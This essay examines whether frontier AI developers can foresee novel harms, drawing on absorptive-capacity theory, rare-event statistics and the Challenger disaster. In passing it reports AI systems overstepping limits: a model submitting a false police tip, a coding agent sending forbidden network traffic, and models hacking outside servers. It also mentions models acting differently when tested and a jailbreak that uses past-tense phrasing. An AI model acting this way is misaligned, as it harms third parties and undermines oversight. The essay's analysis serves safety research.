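# Can AI companies foresee new kinds of harm while they compete?

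## What does it mean to anticipate a new AI harm?

Anticipating a harm means working out what could go wrong with a technology before it does, and acting on the answer. In *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025) point to regulations, corporate policies and academic conferences that now require this of people who build artificial intelligence. The demands are greatest on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies compete in a market that rewards speed, and some of the harms they are supposed to foresee have not happened yet.

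A small case from 2026 illustrates the difficulty of anticipating a new AI harm. On the night of 18 July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police page listing unsolved murders, Claude filled in the tip form, wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description in the area, and submitted it. Anthropic had forbidden the model to sign in anywhere, open accounts, give out personal data, buy things or send anything destructive, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to a company statement quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The tip went to the site's spam and never reached homicide investigators, which makes it a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The Business Times,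 in *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, described it as the first known instance of an AI apparently trying to pass a bogus tip to the authorities.

Anthropic had tested the model before releasing it. The summary of the *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with it, lists assessments of the model's safeguards, behaviour when working autonomously, broad alignment, possible welfare, tendency to cheat on tests and usefulness to someone building dangerous weapons. A false witness statement fits loosely under autonomous work, but nothing in the list would have prompted a tester to look for one.

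### Novel harms and the three failures

A novel harm is one for which a company has no category, test or past incident when it makes its decision. Whether a harm is novel therefore depends on the company and the date. Police have always received false tips from people, but Anthropic had not thought that its own software might send one during a routine exercise. Harms can also be more or less novel. Anthropic knew that a model with web access might do unwanted things, so it had forbidden purchases and logins, but it had no rule specific enough to cover false tips. Many real cases are probably partly familiar in this way.

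Companies fail to anticipate harms in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy. Sometimes nobody imagined the harm, as with the police form. Sometimes people saw signs of it but misunderstood them. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that a firewall flagged forbidden traffic from the training servers of a coding agent's developers. They took it for a faulty setting or an outside break-in, and traced it to the agent only later, by comparing the logs. And sometimes people understood the harm but acted late or not at all.

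Outsiders find that last failure the hardest to establish, because they would have to know who knew what, and when. Emotional reliance on chatbots may be an example. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) refers to the company's earlier work on the subject, but OpenAI did not announce until that publication, in October 2025, that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. The earlier work does not prove that OpenAI knew how serious the harm could be, so the delay could equally be a failure of understanding.

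### A hazard missing from the sum

Risk analysts usually describe a risk by its probability and its severity. For a list of hazards they multiply the two and add up the products:

R = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ

where p is the chance of each hazard and d the damage it would do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, want AI companies to state in terms of probability and severity how much risk they will accept.

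When a hazard is known but its frequency is not, measurement can narrow the uncertainty. Psychosis among chatbot users is now such a hazard. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, describe reports that associate delusional thinking with intensive chatbot use. They suggest provisionally that users' existing vulnerabilities interact with chatbots' errors and sycophancy, or tendency to agree with users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These estimates are uncertain because such cases are so rare. If one message in ten thousand is a true case, a detector that wrongly flags one in a thousand ordinary messages will raise about ten false alarms for every true case. The clinicians who judged the model's answers also agreed with one another only 71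 to 77% of the time. Still, OpenAI had an estimate it could work on improving.

A hazard with no category is left out of the sum, whatever its size and however carefully the analyst estimates the other terms. The analyst can add a term called "other", but has little basis for estimating its p and d, and no idea which countermeasure to choose. Before OpenAI could estimate how often a harm occurred, someone had to identify its category. The company's procedure begins by mapping the types of potential harm. It then measures them, checks its definitions with outside experts, changes the model and measures again. More than 170 clinicians helped with the work, and OpenAI created new test sets for emotional reliance and mental health to go with the updated model.

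Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026, left out the platforms on which contractors chat with its models to give feedback. As The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company later discovered this gap in its safeguards. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, but it revised its assessment for February from "very low" to "low" and wrote that there was now an increased likelihood of "other, similar issues unknown to us". That inference is sound, because one omission is evidence about how the company drew up its whole list of risks. Adding up the risks on such a list can reveal little more than this about hazards that nobody has named.

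### Why AI makes foresight hard

A general-purpose AI model, unlike a brake pad, has no fixed use. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concludes that the variety of possible uses makes it very difficult to design tests for every way a model can fail. Researchers have bypassed safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Developers also never meet most of the people who use their models, many of whom reach them through another firm's product. In one experiment cited in the report, researchers tuned models to sound warm or empathetic. The error rate rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, with errors that included support for conspiracy theories and unsafe medical advice, while scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

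Developers cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge from training, because its mathematical objective captures only part of what they want. *Let It Flow* describes a behaviour that nobody had asked for and that set off a firewall.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was Anthropic's third major release in two months, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Launches Cheaper AI Model Claude Haiku 4.5* (2025). At this pace, a company that holds a model back for more tests may lose market share to a less cautious rival. This is one form of competitive pressure, which is the expected loss of customers, money, staff or standing from moving more slowly than others.

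Finally, many AI harms fall on third parties. The Philadelphia police had no part in the test and learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. Economists would call the harm to such people an externality and expect the company to spend too little on preventing it. The company also learns less about these harms, because an injured stranger, unlike a customer, may never find out whose software to complain about.

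Aviation became safe by learning from accidents. Investigators studied crashes, regulators turned the findings into rules, and manufacturers built the next aircraft to meet them. Stelling and colleagues contrast this gradual process with frontier AI, where some harms could be irreversible or global, capabilities may improve before safeguards exist, a capable model might hide its abilities from testers, and developers face competitive pressure. Learning from accidents works only if society can survive the accident, investigators can find its cause, and the technology changes slowly enough for the new rules to still apply. Airliners meet these conditions, but frontier developers replace their models within months and often cannot explain why a model produced a given output.

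AI companies can still learn a good deal from accidents, as long as the worst one doesn't come first. The false tip was small enough to learn from. Some experts in AP's *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* took a similar view of the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models into the servers of the AI startup Hugging Face, seeing it as part of the trial and error of improving a technology.

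### How frontier developers look for risks

Before release, developers run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it tends to behave. They also do red teaming, in which people or models attack a system to find its faults before others do. After release, they monitor use for signs of trouble. Most large developers have tied these activities together in a safety framework, a published document that states which risks the company tracks, which thresholds it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses one.

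Companies do much of this work themselves. Outside specialists join some red teams, and several developers pay members of the public who report flaws. Independent evaluators also take part. For example, Anthropic engaged the research organisation METR to investigate incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked outside systems. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 created a framework under which the federal government can vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release.

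These methods work best on hazards that someone has already listed. An evaluation measures what its designers chose to measure, and some models now recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Red teams can search more freely, but what they find depends on who is on the team, what instructions they get and how many rounds of attack they have time for. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risk does not mean the risk is low.

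Safety frameworks are weakest at anticipating new kinds of harm. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from older high-risk industries. Most companies tracked two to four kinds of risk, typically chosen from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI systems. Every company scored between 0 and 10% on processes for identifying new kinds of risk. Amazon and the Emirati firm G42 signalled that red teaming might reveal new risks, and Nvidia said it might test for "emerging risks", but none of them described how it would discover a kind of risk it did not already track.

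The study graded written commitments, so a company may well do more than it has promised. But the scores show that outsiders could hold a company to little of this work. Minimum compliance means doing only what a rule or published promise requires, and under these frameworks a company could comply fully without looking beyond its list of hazards. Adaptive safety work means looking for hazards outside the current list and changing the list after finding them.

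### Foresight joined to action

Katzman and colleagues think that AI practitioners are wrong from the start to treat anticipation as prediction. According to the research they review, many computer scientists consider the task impossible or believe that bad outcomes will follow whatever they design. Those who try tend to name a few harms from technical errors and propose no remedy. Katzman and colleagues instead draw on futures studies, safety engineering and the literature on governing new technologies to develop a process called P-FAGE, which stands for planning, foresight, action and governance, and evaluation.

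In their imagined example, the US Department of Veterans Affairs offers a chatbot to veterans waiting for a mental health appointment. In the planning step, the team decides who takes part, what to study, which outcomes and methods to consider, and how it will respond to what it finds. In the foresight step, it develops scenarios, such as veterans coming to depend on the chatbot or the department citing heavy use as a reason to cut in-person care. The action step might produce an emergency protocol and a commitment not to use the chatbot to save money. If the risk remains too high, the team should consider not deploying the system. The action step also includes monitoring and a way for users to report problems, because some harm will get through anyway.

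The most distinctive part of the argument is in the evaluation step. Suppose the team foresees that veterans will drop out of counselling, changes the design, and the veterans stay. The forecast turned out false even though the process succeeded, so evaluators should not judge the team by its accuracy. They should ask how the team conducted its foresight, what it wrote down and whether it acted on what it learned. Katzman returns to the point in his solo work *Governing AI Proactively* (2025), which aims for "anticipatory capacity", meaning the methods, resources and freedom to foresee a wider range of scenarios, prevent harms, and respond well to those that occur anyway. The OECD similarly advises governments to create knowledge about possible futures and make it actionable.

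A drawback of this view is that when a harm never occurs, a record of good process can't show whether the team prevented it or it was never going to happen. Katzman and colleagues synthesize earlier literature and do not test whether teams that follow the four steps prevent more harm than teams that do not. Their account is still the more useful one for a company, because a company's forecast about its own product, unlike a weather forecast, should lead to changes in the thing being forecast.

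### The sceptic's objection

The philosopher Seth Lazar defends a limited kind of foresight in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Sceptics will object that nobody can foresee a truly unknown harm, because anyone who could describe it would already have a category for it. They will say that telling companies to look for such harms would lead to either empty paperwork or science fiction. The essay takes up a related criticism, that people who dwell on hypothetical future harms neglect the ones already happening. According to a summary by MINT Lab, *Published by Knight First Amendment Institute*, Lazar finds purely reactive ethics inadequate, but thinks speculation is irresponsible when it goes beyond the futures that people can meaningfully foresee today.

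The sceptic is right on the logic, but a company that cannot name a harm in advance can still shorten the time between its first occurrence and someone understanding it. Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. An earlier incident took far longer to notice. Reuters, in *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, reported that one of the company's models had hacked external systems during a test in January 2026 and that nobody noticed until August. Anthropic had by then searched 141,006 test sessions but overlooked the batch that contained this one. It began that review only after the Hugging Face break-in at a rival.

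The shorter delay in the later case does not prove that Anthropic was learning, because any incident that happened in July and came to light by September must have had a short delay. But in both cases the company had run the tests itself and could have looked sooner, and it began to look once it had a reason to, after another company's accident.

Some precautions also work without a category for the harm. The firewall in *Let It Flow* had rules only about forbidden traffic, not misbehaving agents, but it still raised the alarm. After the false tip, Anthropic restricted some types of internet access for models during the testing phase of training, as Business Standard reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Such a limit blocks unforeseen harms as well as foreseen ones.

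Recognising a harm quickly helps little if its first occurrence is catastrophic, and for such harms the sceptic's objection still largely holds. For harms that begin small or give some warning, the delay in recognising them depends heavily on who sees the early signs. One engineer may take an odd log entry for a faulty setting while another sees something new, depending largely on what they already know. Organisation theorists study this role of prior knowledge in firms and call it absorptive capacity.

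## What must a company already know to recognise an unfamiliar harm?

Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They were writing about innovation, and argued that this ability depends largely on what a firm's staff already know about related subjects. They used this to explain why firms that do their own research make better use of other people's. Similarly, when a company receives an early sign of an unfamiliar harm, someone must see that the information matters, work out what it means and change the product.

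### Learning builds on prior knowledge

Cohen and Levinthal begin with individuals, who store new information by linking it to concepts they already remember. A person with many concepts and links between them therefore learns more from the same evidence. This web of concepts and links is a knowledge structure. In one experiment they describe, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second one, Lisp, much more effectively than students who started with Lisp. The Pascal students better understood what the programming concepts meant.

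Learning is therefore hardest in fields new to the learner, and expertise grows in small steps. Learning also takes effort. The psychologist Harry Harlow suggested that if learners stop practising one type of problem before they have mastered it, little of the skill carries over to the next type. If so, an afternoon's training in mental health would probably not enable a team of engineers to spot a new psychological harm.

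A company looking for novel harms also cannot tell which subject the useful information will come from. Cohen and Levinthal argue that a diverse background helps most in this situation, because it makes new information more likely to relate to something already known. An engineer reading the log of Claude's test on the Philadelphia police page might see a form that the model had filled in successfully. A former detective might see wasted hours, or suspicion falling on an innocent person, because they know about false tips from people, even if they have never seen one written by software.

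### Gatekeepers, colleagues and consultants

A firm's absorptive capacity depends on more than its employees' individual knowledge, because information has to get from the person who first encounters it to the person who can use it. Many firms rely on a gatekeeper, someone who follows outside developments and explains them to colleagues. This works when colleagues have the background to understand the information and everyone knows who in the firm needs it. When technology changes quickly and unpredictably, nobody knows in advance who will need it, so Cohen and Levinthal recommend exposing a broad range of staff to outside developments instead.

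If a single team at an AI company reads outside reports of harm, that team is a gatekeeper of this kind. Suppose a doctor writes in about patients who stay up all night talking to a chatbot. The report might be relevant to the staff who train the model's tone, the designers of the app or the people who set usage limits. The team has to guess which group needs it, and then explain to engineers why lost sleep is a medical warning sign.

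Colleagues need enough shared knowledge to talk to each other, but their knowledge must also differ enough for them to notice different things. A group whose members all share one specialised language communicates well internally but may lose touch with outside sources. At the extreme, it rejects ideas because they came from elsewhere. Cohen and Levinthal cite a study of research project groups whose members communicated less with outsiders and other groups the longer they had worked together. Cohen and Levinthal favour partly overlapping knowledge, with members also knowing who knows what. Japanese firms pursued both by posting researchers to marketing or manufacturing, often for several years.

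Later research on firms gives some support for having broad knowledge. *Absorptive Capacity* (van den Bosch, van Wijk and Volberda, 2003) reviews a study in which firms that shared knowledge across units drew on a broader range of it. Firms with broader knowledge also explored new fields more, relative to refining what they already did. This correlation does not prove that one caused the other.

Cohen and Levinthal think that buying missing knowledge through hiring, consulting or acquisitions has limited value when that knowledge must be combined with the firm's other work. Much of what an expert needs to know concerns the firm itself, including its routines, products and unwritten habits, and people learn this only by working there. In research Cohen and Levinthal cite, new technical staff took considerable time to integrate, especially those who developed products and processes.

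The clinicians who advised OpenAI on signs of distress were answering a question the company had already asked. Consultants have less chance to raise a question nobody at the company has thought of, because they see only what the company chooses to show them.

Differences between organisations also make it harder for them to learn from each other. van den Bosch and colleagues describe research by Lane and Lubatkin, who argue that how well one firm learns from another depends on how similar they are in basic knowledge, structure, pay and ideas of what knowledge is for. The best partner is similar in these ways but has a different speciality. A frontier developer and a psychiatric hospital differ in nearly all these ways, so a partnership between them would probably need more work than one between two software firms.

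### Lockout

What a firm learns this year affects how easily it can learn next year, so its absorptive capacity depends on past choices as well as present ones. Knowledge also improves a firm's forecasts, because staff who understand a field can judge early developments in it.

When a firm stops investing in a fast-moving field, its staff no longer recognise the signals that would change their minds about it, so the firm sees no reason to return. If it does notice what it is missing, catching up costs more than keeping up would have. Cohen and Levinthal call this lockout. They apply the argument to the calculator industry's change from electromechanical to electronic machines, when several established firms left the business.

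Lockout can result from a series of decisions not to invest, each reasonable given what the firm knew at the time. A related problem is the competency trap, which Levitt and March described in 1988. A firm gets good results from an inferior method, so it keeps practising that method and never gains enough experience with a better one to make it worth using. An AI company whose testers become expert at finding familiar faults could fall into this trap, because any new method would at first find fewer faults per hour.

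Suppose a developer closes a small group that studies how chatbots affect children's learning, which saves money in the next budget. Two model generations later, teachers report that pupils can no longer explain their own homework, and nobody at the company can tell whether this is a new problem or an old complaint about technology. Rebuilding the group would mean hiring people, teaching them about the models and catching up on several years of research.

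Lockout also influences what firms aim for. Cohen and Levinthal divide firms into proactive ones, such as Hewlett-Packard and Sony, which set their goals by the opportunities they can see, and reactive ones, which look for something new only after a measure such as profit or market share falls short. Proactive firms do more research, which shows them more opportunities, while reactive firms do little and see few, so both patterns tend to last. Cohen and Levinthal add that the two kinds can coexist only in a forgiving market, since in semiconductors only firms that aggressively pursued technical opportunities appeared to survive.

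The same company may be proactive in one subject and reactive in another. Van den Bosch and colleagues expect firms in stable surroundings to turn inward and become reactive, and firms in turbulent ones to work at broadening their knowledge. Frontier AI is turbulent, but the changes that threaten a developer's survival are in model capabilities. A developer soon loses customers if it falls behind on capabilities, but it may lose none if it knows little about schoolchildren. Anthropic's review of its old test sessions was also reactive, although the accident that prompted it was a rival's.

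Cohen and Levinthal point out that a firm needs some absorptive capacity to see the value of building more. For example, a company with no psychologist has nobody who can identify the warnings a psychologist would have caught.

### An equation for the stock of knowledge

Cohen and Levinthal had set out a formal version of the argument a year earlier. The abstract of Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, states the main assumption, that firms invest in research both to innovate and to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. The economic model behind it, as Dreyfus, in *Industry Cohesion & Knowledge Sharing*, restates it, is

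z = M + γ(θΣMⱼ + T)

The symbols mean the following:

- z is the knowledge that the firm adds to its stock in one period.
- M is the firm's own investment in research.
- ΣMⱼ is the research of all the other firms in the industry, added together.
- θ is the share of that research that leaks out, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it).
- T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university research.
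- γ is absorptive capacity, the share of the available outside knowledge that the firm can take in and use, also from 0 to 1.

A firm's ability to use outside knowledge, γ, rises with the amount of research it does itself, M, though by less and less. It is lower when the outside knowledge is harder to learn. A firm that cuts its research therefore makes fewer discoveries of its own and is less able to use everyone else's.

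In an invented example, a firm produces 10 units of knowledge itself (M) and absorbs a fraction γ = 0.6 of an outside pool of 40 units (θΣMⱼ + T), so it adds 10 + 0.6 × 40 = 34 units. If M halves to 5 and γ falls to 0.3, the firm adds only 5 + 0.3 × 40 = 17. Of the 17 units lost, 5 were the firm's own and 12 came from outside, so a manager who counted only the firm's own findings would see less than a third of the loss.

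Halving γ is a severe assumption, because γ cannot fall below 0.3 in this example if a firm with no research absorbs nothing and each extra unit of research helps a little less than the one before. Dreyfus uses the formula γ = 1 − e^(−M/δ), where δ is the difficulty of learning. If δ is set so that γ is 0.6 when M is 10, γ falls only to about 0.37 when M is 5. The firm then adds just under 20 units, and still loses more of other people's knowledge than of its own.

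A single γ can also hide a blind spot, because absorptive capacity is specific to a field. Suppose 30 of the 40 outside units concern machine learning and security, and 10 concern clinical psychology and education. A firm that absorbs 80% of the technical knowledge and none of the rest takes in 24 units, as before, so its total is still 34. It will recognise a new attack on its models but miss what psychologists have found out about its users.

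### Evidence for and against the theory

Cohen and Levinthal tested their model on 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturing firms, using data on research spending from 1975 to 1977 and a survey of laboratory managers. They reasoned that knowledge from basic science is harder to absorb than knowledge from applied science because it isn't tailored to a firm's needs. They therefore predicted that firms would spend more on their own research in industries where basic science mattered more to progress. The data supported this prediction, and showed no such pattern for applied science except in computer science, which they suggest may have been because that field was moving so fast. They did not measure how much firms learned, but inferred it from their spending.

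Many studies have since supported the idea. Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, list studies of industries in thirteen OECD countries, of individual firms and of pharmaceutical research. But a study of computer modem makers that van den Bosch and colleagues review found that product development improved with absorptive capacity only up to a point, then got worse.

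*R&D/Returns Causality* presents more damaging evidence. It tests whether research spending makes firms better at learning, or whether some firms are better at research and therefore spend more on it. The effect of absorptive capacity was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for differences in how much firms gain from research. If that result is right and also holds for knowledge about harm, a company that hires psychologists because a more perceptive rival employs them may not become more perceptive.

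Leahy and Neary accept that absorptive capacity matters but find faults in the 1989 model. In that model, the harder outside knowledge is to absorb, the more each extra unit of a firm's own research helps. They argue that this cannot hold when absorption is nearly impossible, because a little more research then makes hardly any difference. A developer that knows almost nothing about education may gain little from a first small investment in the subject, which fits Harlow's point about half-learned skills.

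The evidence on individual learners is more direct than the evidence on firms. The Pascal experiment compared people with and without the relevant background, while most studies of firms use research spending as a stand-in for what employees know. We can therefore be more confident that a person without clinical knowledge will miss clinical signs than that a company's hazard detection will improve in proportion to its research budget.

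### What AI developers know and what they may lack

Cohen and Levinthal observe that a firm's absorptive capacity grows as a by-product of its routine work when the new knowledge is close to what it already does. Learning about distant subjects takes deliberate effort, which may not even occur to managers. Frontier developers train models and defend valuable servers, so they learn about machine learning and computer security as they work. This work teaches them much less about clinical psychology, working life, schools or the people on whom other organisations use their models.

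Outsiders can't easily establish how many such specialists each developer employs, but the public record fits this pattern. The risks that Stelling and colleagues found in most companies' safety frameworks call for little knowledge of classrooms or workplaces. But the companies may have chosen these risks because they could be catastrophic, not because they were the ones the companies understood best. OpenAI's use of outside clinicians may not mean it lacks its own, since a company with psychiatrists on staff might still want independent ones.

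Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree too readily with users, shows why a company needs knowledge of more than one subject. A machine-learning engineer knows how training produces this behaviour, but sees it as a source of inaccurate answers and tries to make the model more accurate. A psychiatrist knows that constant agreement might strengthen a vulnerable person's delusion. Cohen and Levinthal stress that some of this varied knowledge must be held by the same people. At a minimum, the engineer must know enough psychiatry to mention the behaviour to a psychiatrist.

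A company may need to acquire different kinds of knowledge in different ways. Lim (2000), in *Basic Research, Applied Research and Innovation in the Semiconductor and Pharmaceutical Industries*, finds that a firm's own research helps it absorb the knowledge of a scientific discipline, that other mechanisms suit knowledge of a particular domain, and that ties to universities and other firms matter. A developer could therefore hire researchers to keep up with clinical psychology, but it would probably learn more about how a warehouse uses its model to assign shifts by talking to the warehouse's staff. Much of what affected people know has not been written down, and Cohen and Levinthal note that such knowledge is harder to assimilate.

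A developer's staff can ask its own models about psychology, labour law or teaching, which makes answers easier to get. But somebody still has to think of the question, supply the unusual detail from the log and judge whether the answer is important. An engineer who notices nothing strange in the log has no reason to ask. A company could instead have a model check every log for what a clinician would ask about, but it would first need to know that clinicians' questions were worth asking.

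### Does a theory about profit apply to harm?

The account of how people learn should apply to harms without much change, since the Pascal students would have had the same advantage whether or not anyone made money from it. The account of why firms invest in learning is harder to apply.

In the 1989 model, every addition to a firm's knowledge raises its earnings. Knowledge of a harm often lowers them, at least at first, because it can delay a release, make a product less engaging or become evidence in a lawsuit. A profit-seeking company might therefore know what ten psychologists would add and still hire two. Aghion and Jaravel (2015), in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, argue that private markets do not fully reward the social value of absorptive capacity. Their argument concerns countries catching up with more advanced ones, but the shortfall is probably larger for knowledge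 that mainly benefits people outside the company, and rivals can copy a safety finding for free. They also note that when absorptive capacity is very low, further outside knowledge may not strengthen the incentive to build it. By this reasoning, a growing medical literature on chatbots might not prompt a company with nobody able to read it to hire someone who can.

Firms also get less feedback about harm than about missed profits. A firm that overlooks a profitable idea may find out when a rival sells it. Cohen and Levinthal cite research on how much firms learn from close relationships with their buyers and suppliers, but a firm has no such relationship with an injured stranger. A reactive firm starts looking when its profits fall, and harm to outsiders may never affect its profits. Publicity, lawsuits and regulation can alert the firm, usually after the damage.

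The equation is also limited when applied to harm because it assumes that somebody outside the firm already knows something useful. If nobody does, the pool of outside knowledge is empty, z equals M, and even a γ of 1 adds nothing. Many novel harms are new only to the company. Clinicians knew about delusions and dependence before there were chatbots, so a developer had plenty to absorb. But there may be no outside literature on a failure that arises only inside a new kind of model, and the company then has to discover it. Cohen and Levinthal argue that creating knowledge requires the same kind of background as absorbing it, so staff with broad expertise should still help. The rest of the theory has little to add in that case.

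Studies of absorptive capacity still deal mainly with commercial knowledge. Van den Bosch and colleagues discuss outcomes such as new products and wealth creation. *The network advantage* (2026) applies the concept to AI patents and argues that firms with more absorptive capacity are better at turning AI research into products for the market.

Tran's *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of 72 references, comes closer to safety by applying the concept to how states and public institutions govern AI. Tran argues that institutions must not only recognise and retain knowledge but also get evidence of a mistake to a body with the power to require a correction, while a workable alternative is still available. A ministry may learn that a system is failing but be unable to leave its supplier. Companies can fail in the same way when a safety researcher understands a harm but cannot stop a release.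 Tran's national indicators largely don't measure how such corrections work, so they cannot show that institutions with more of this capacity correct mistakes sooner.

A direct test would compare how long different AI developers took to recognise the same harm, and what expertise each had on its staff when the first signs appeared. It would need internal records, because companies may recognise a harm before they announce it. Until someone does such a study, the case for a staff with broad expertise depends on the psychology of learning and on an analogy with commercial research.

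### Learning from rare events

Companies also learn from their own experience, but it teaches them little about rare events. If a harm occurs in one conversation in 100,000, a test of 10,000 conversations will contain no example of it about nine times in ten. A company with hundreds of millions of users would still cause it every day.

Statisticians can estimate the probability that the next observation will be of a kind that has not appeared before, which they call the missing mass. A standard estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the share of observations whose kind has appeared exactly once. If a company has recorded 10,000 incidents and 20 of them are the only one of their kind, the estimated chance that its next incident will be of a new kind is about one in 500.

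Mossel and Ohannessian's *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2019) proves that, without further assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the missing mass (the total probability of outcomes not yet observed) relative to its true size. When the true value is tiny, the estimate may be wrong by a large factor. The mathematics also assumes that every observation comes from one unchanging source, whereas developers keep replacing their models. Even a perfect estimate would give only the probability p for the "other" term in a sum of risks, not the damage d.

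People can also underestimate rare harms when they have few similar cases to draw on. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* discusses models in which people choose whatever worked best in the most similar past situations. In one example, the risky choice occasionally loses 10 points. Just after a loss, few past situations look similar, so the simulated decision-makers rely on fewer than five cases and tend to give the rare loss too little weight. When the last three results contain no loss, they rely on about 44 cases and are unlikely to make this mistake. If a loss comes one time in twenty, five cases will contain none about three times in four, and 44 cases will contain none about one time in ten. These models describe individuals making repeated choices, and a company can keep better records than a person's memory, but a safety team facing an unusual incident has the same shortage of comparable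 cases.

In *The Myopia of Learning* (1993), Levinthal and James March argue that organisations that learn from experience tend to overlook distant times, distant places and failures. People get better at tasks they do often and get quick feedback on, so they do more of them. An AI company gets feedback on a model's coding ability within hours. It may wait years to learn whether the model weakened users' skills, and may never hear from people in a country where it has no staff. A run of successful releases also gives employees confidence in their testing, even if the tests played no part in the success.

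Organisations with only one or two events to learn from have to learn more from each. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, study how they turn such events into interpretations of history. An organisation needs its members to agree on what happened and to be right about it, and these aims can conflict. March and colleagues caution that the methods they observed guarantee neither. One person could take the false tip landing in a spam folder as proof that the safeguards worked, while another could see it as a lucky escape. The team's first two explanations in *Let It Flow* came from ordinary security work, and both were wrong.

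## Why do organisations miss warnings they already have?

The developers whose firewall caught their own coding agent misread the alarm at first, then compared the logs and found the cause. In other organisations, people have misread a repeated warning for years, until there was a disaster. The British sociologist Barry Turner was one of the first to explain how this happens. In the 1970s he examined public inquiries into three large disasters and found that each had been developing for years.

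### Turner's incubation period

In Turner's model, an organisation starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards and takes precautions based on them. During what he called the incubation period, people overlook or misunderstand events that conflict with these beliefs. Then a single event exposes a gap in defences that everyone had thought secure, and the disaster begins. People revise their beliefs afterwards, often with the help of an inquiry.

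The retrospective *Barry Turner* gives Turner's four reasons why people miss warnings. Fixed beliefs lead them to disregard complaints from outsiders, or to concentrate on a "decoy", a visible problem that hides a larger one. Complicated situations produce more information than people can handle. Some safety rules are out of date or unfamiliar, so nobody notices when people break them. And people are reluctant to fear the worst, so they play down a danger as it grows.

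Turner thought that one person's mistake rarely causes a disaster, because a large disaster needs time and an organisation's resources. He also suggested that organisations coordinate their work partly by getting decision-makers to neglect the same kinds of consideration. If so, colleagues are poorly placed to notice what the others have missed.

He limited the idea of incubation to events that people miss or misperceive. His theory is therefore mostly about signs that people see but do not understand, and less about warnings that they understand and ignore. *Organizational Disasters* (Choo, 2008) covers more of these ignored warnings by adding denial of risk and obstructive organisational structures to the reasons why warnings fail.

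### How NASA came to accept O-ring damage

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven astronauts died. A joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters had failed. The contractor Morton Thiokol had sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup, and used putty to shield them from hot gas.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains the Challenger accident by the normalisation of deviance. Engineers and managers found that the O-rings did not perform as expected, judged this acceptable, and used that judgement as the starting point for the next one. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident documented the process flight by flight in its 1986 report.

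In a 1977 test, a joint in the space shuttle's booster rocket opened under pressure when Thiokol's calculations had said it would close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected in writing, calling Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable" in a 1979 memo, but the design did not change. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas ate 53 thousandths of an inch into one of the rubber rings that sealed the joints. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected gas to touch the rings at all, but nobody reported the damage at the top-level review before the next flight.

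By December 1982, Marshall's managers had accepted that the second ring might not work as a backup. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials signed a waiver. Several managers still believed the second ring would work in all but rare cases.

When a flight in February 1984 damaged rings in two joints, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 90 thousandths of an inch. A laboratory test had shown that a ring with 95 thousandths missing would still seal. NASA accepted erosion on this margin of about 5%, and the expected damage went from none to any amount below the calculated limit.

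In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch up to then. Gas got past the first ring in two of the joints between booster segments and left jet-black soot. Thiokol's engineers told Marshall that low temperature had made the leak more likely, but that the condition was "not desirable" but "acceptable". Their 18-page analysis was cut to a one-page chart for the top-level review, and the chart did not mention temperature.

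On a flight that April, ring erosion exceeded the calculated limit. In a nozzle joint, the first ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, and the second ring also eroded. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for six flights in a row.

NASA and Thiokol concluded that a leak test had missed the bad seal, so they raised the test pressure. But the test could blow holes in the putty, and hot gas reached the rings through these holes. As they raised the pressure in the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Both organisations knew that a higher pressure could cause more erosion, but accepted this to be sure that each ring was in place.

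Vaughan explains why these events did not alarm the people closest to them. Often a flight with little or no damage followed a bad one, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. They assumed an unprecedented event was unlikely to recur, as Thiokol's analysts may have done when they described the January cold as the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Once damage became frequent, engineers took it as a sign that the boosters were behaving as predicted. Every mission also had anomalies in many parts of the shuttle, so another one did not stand out.

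### The burden of proof

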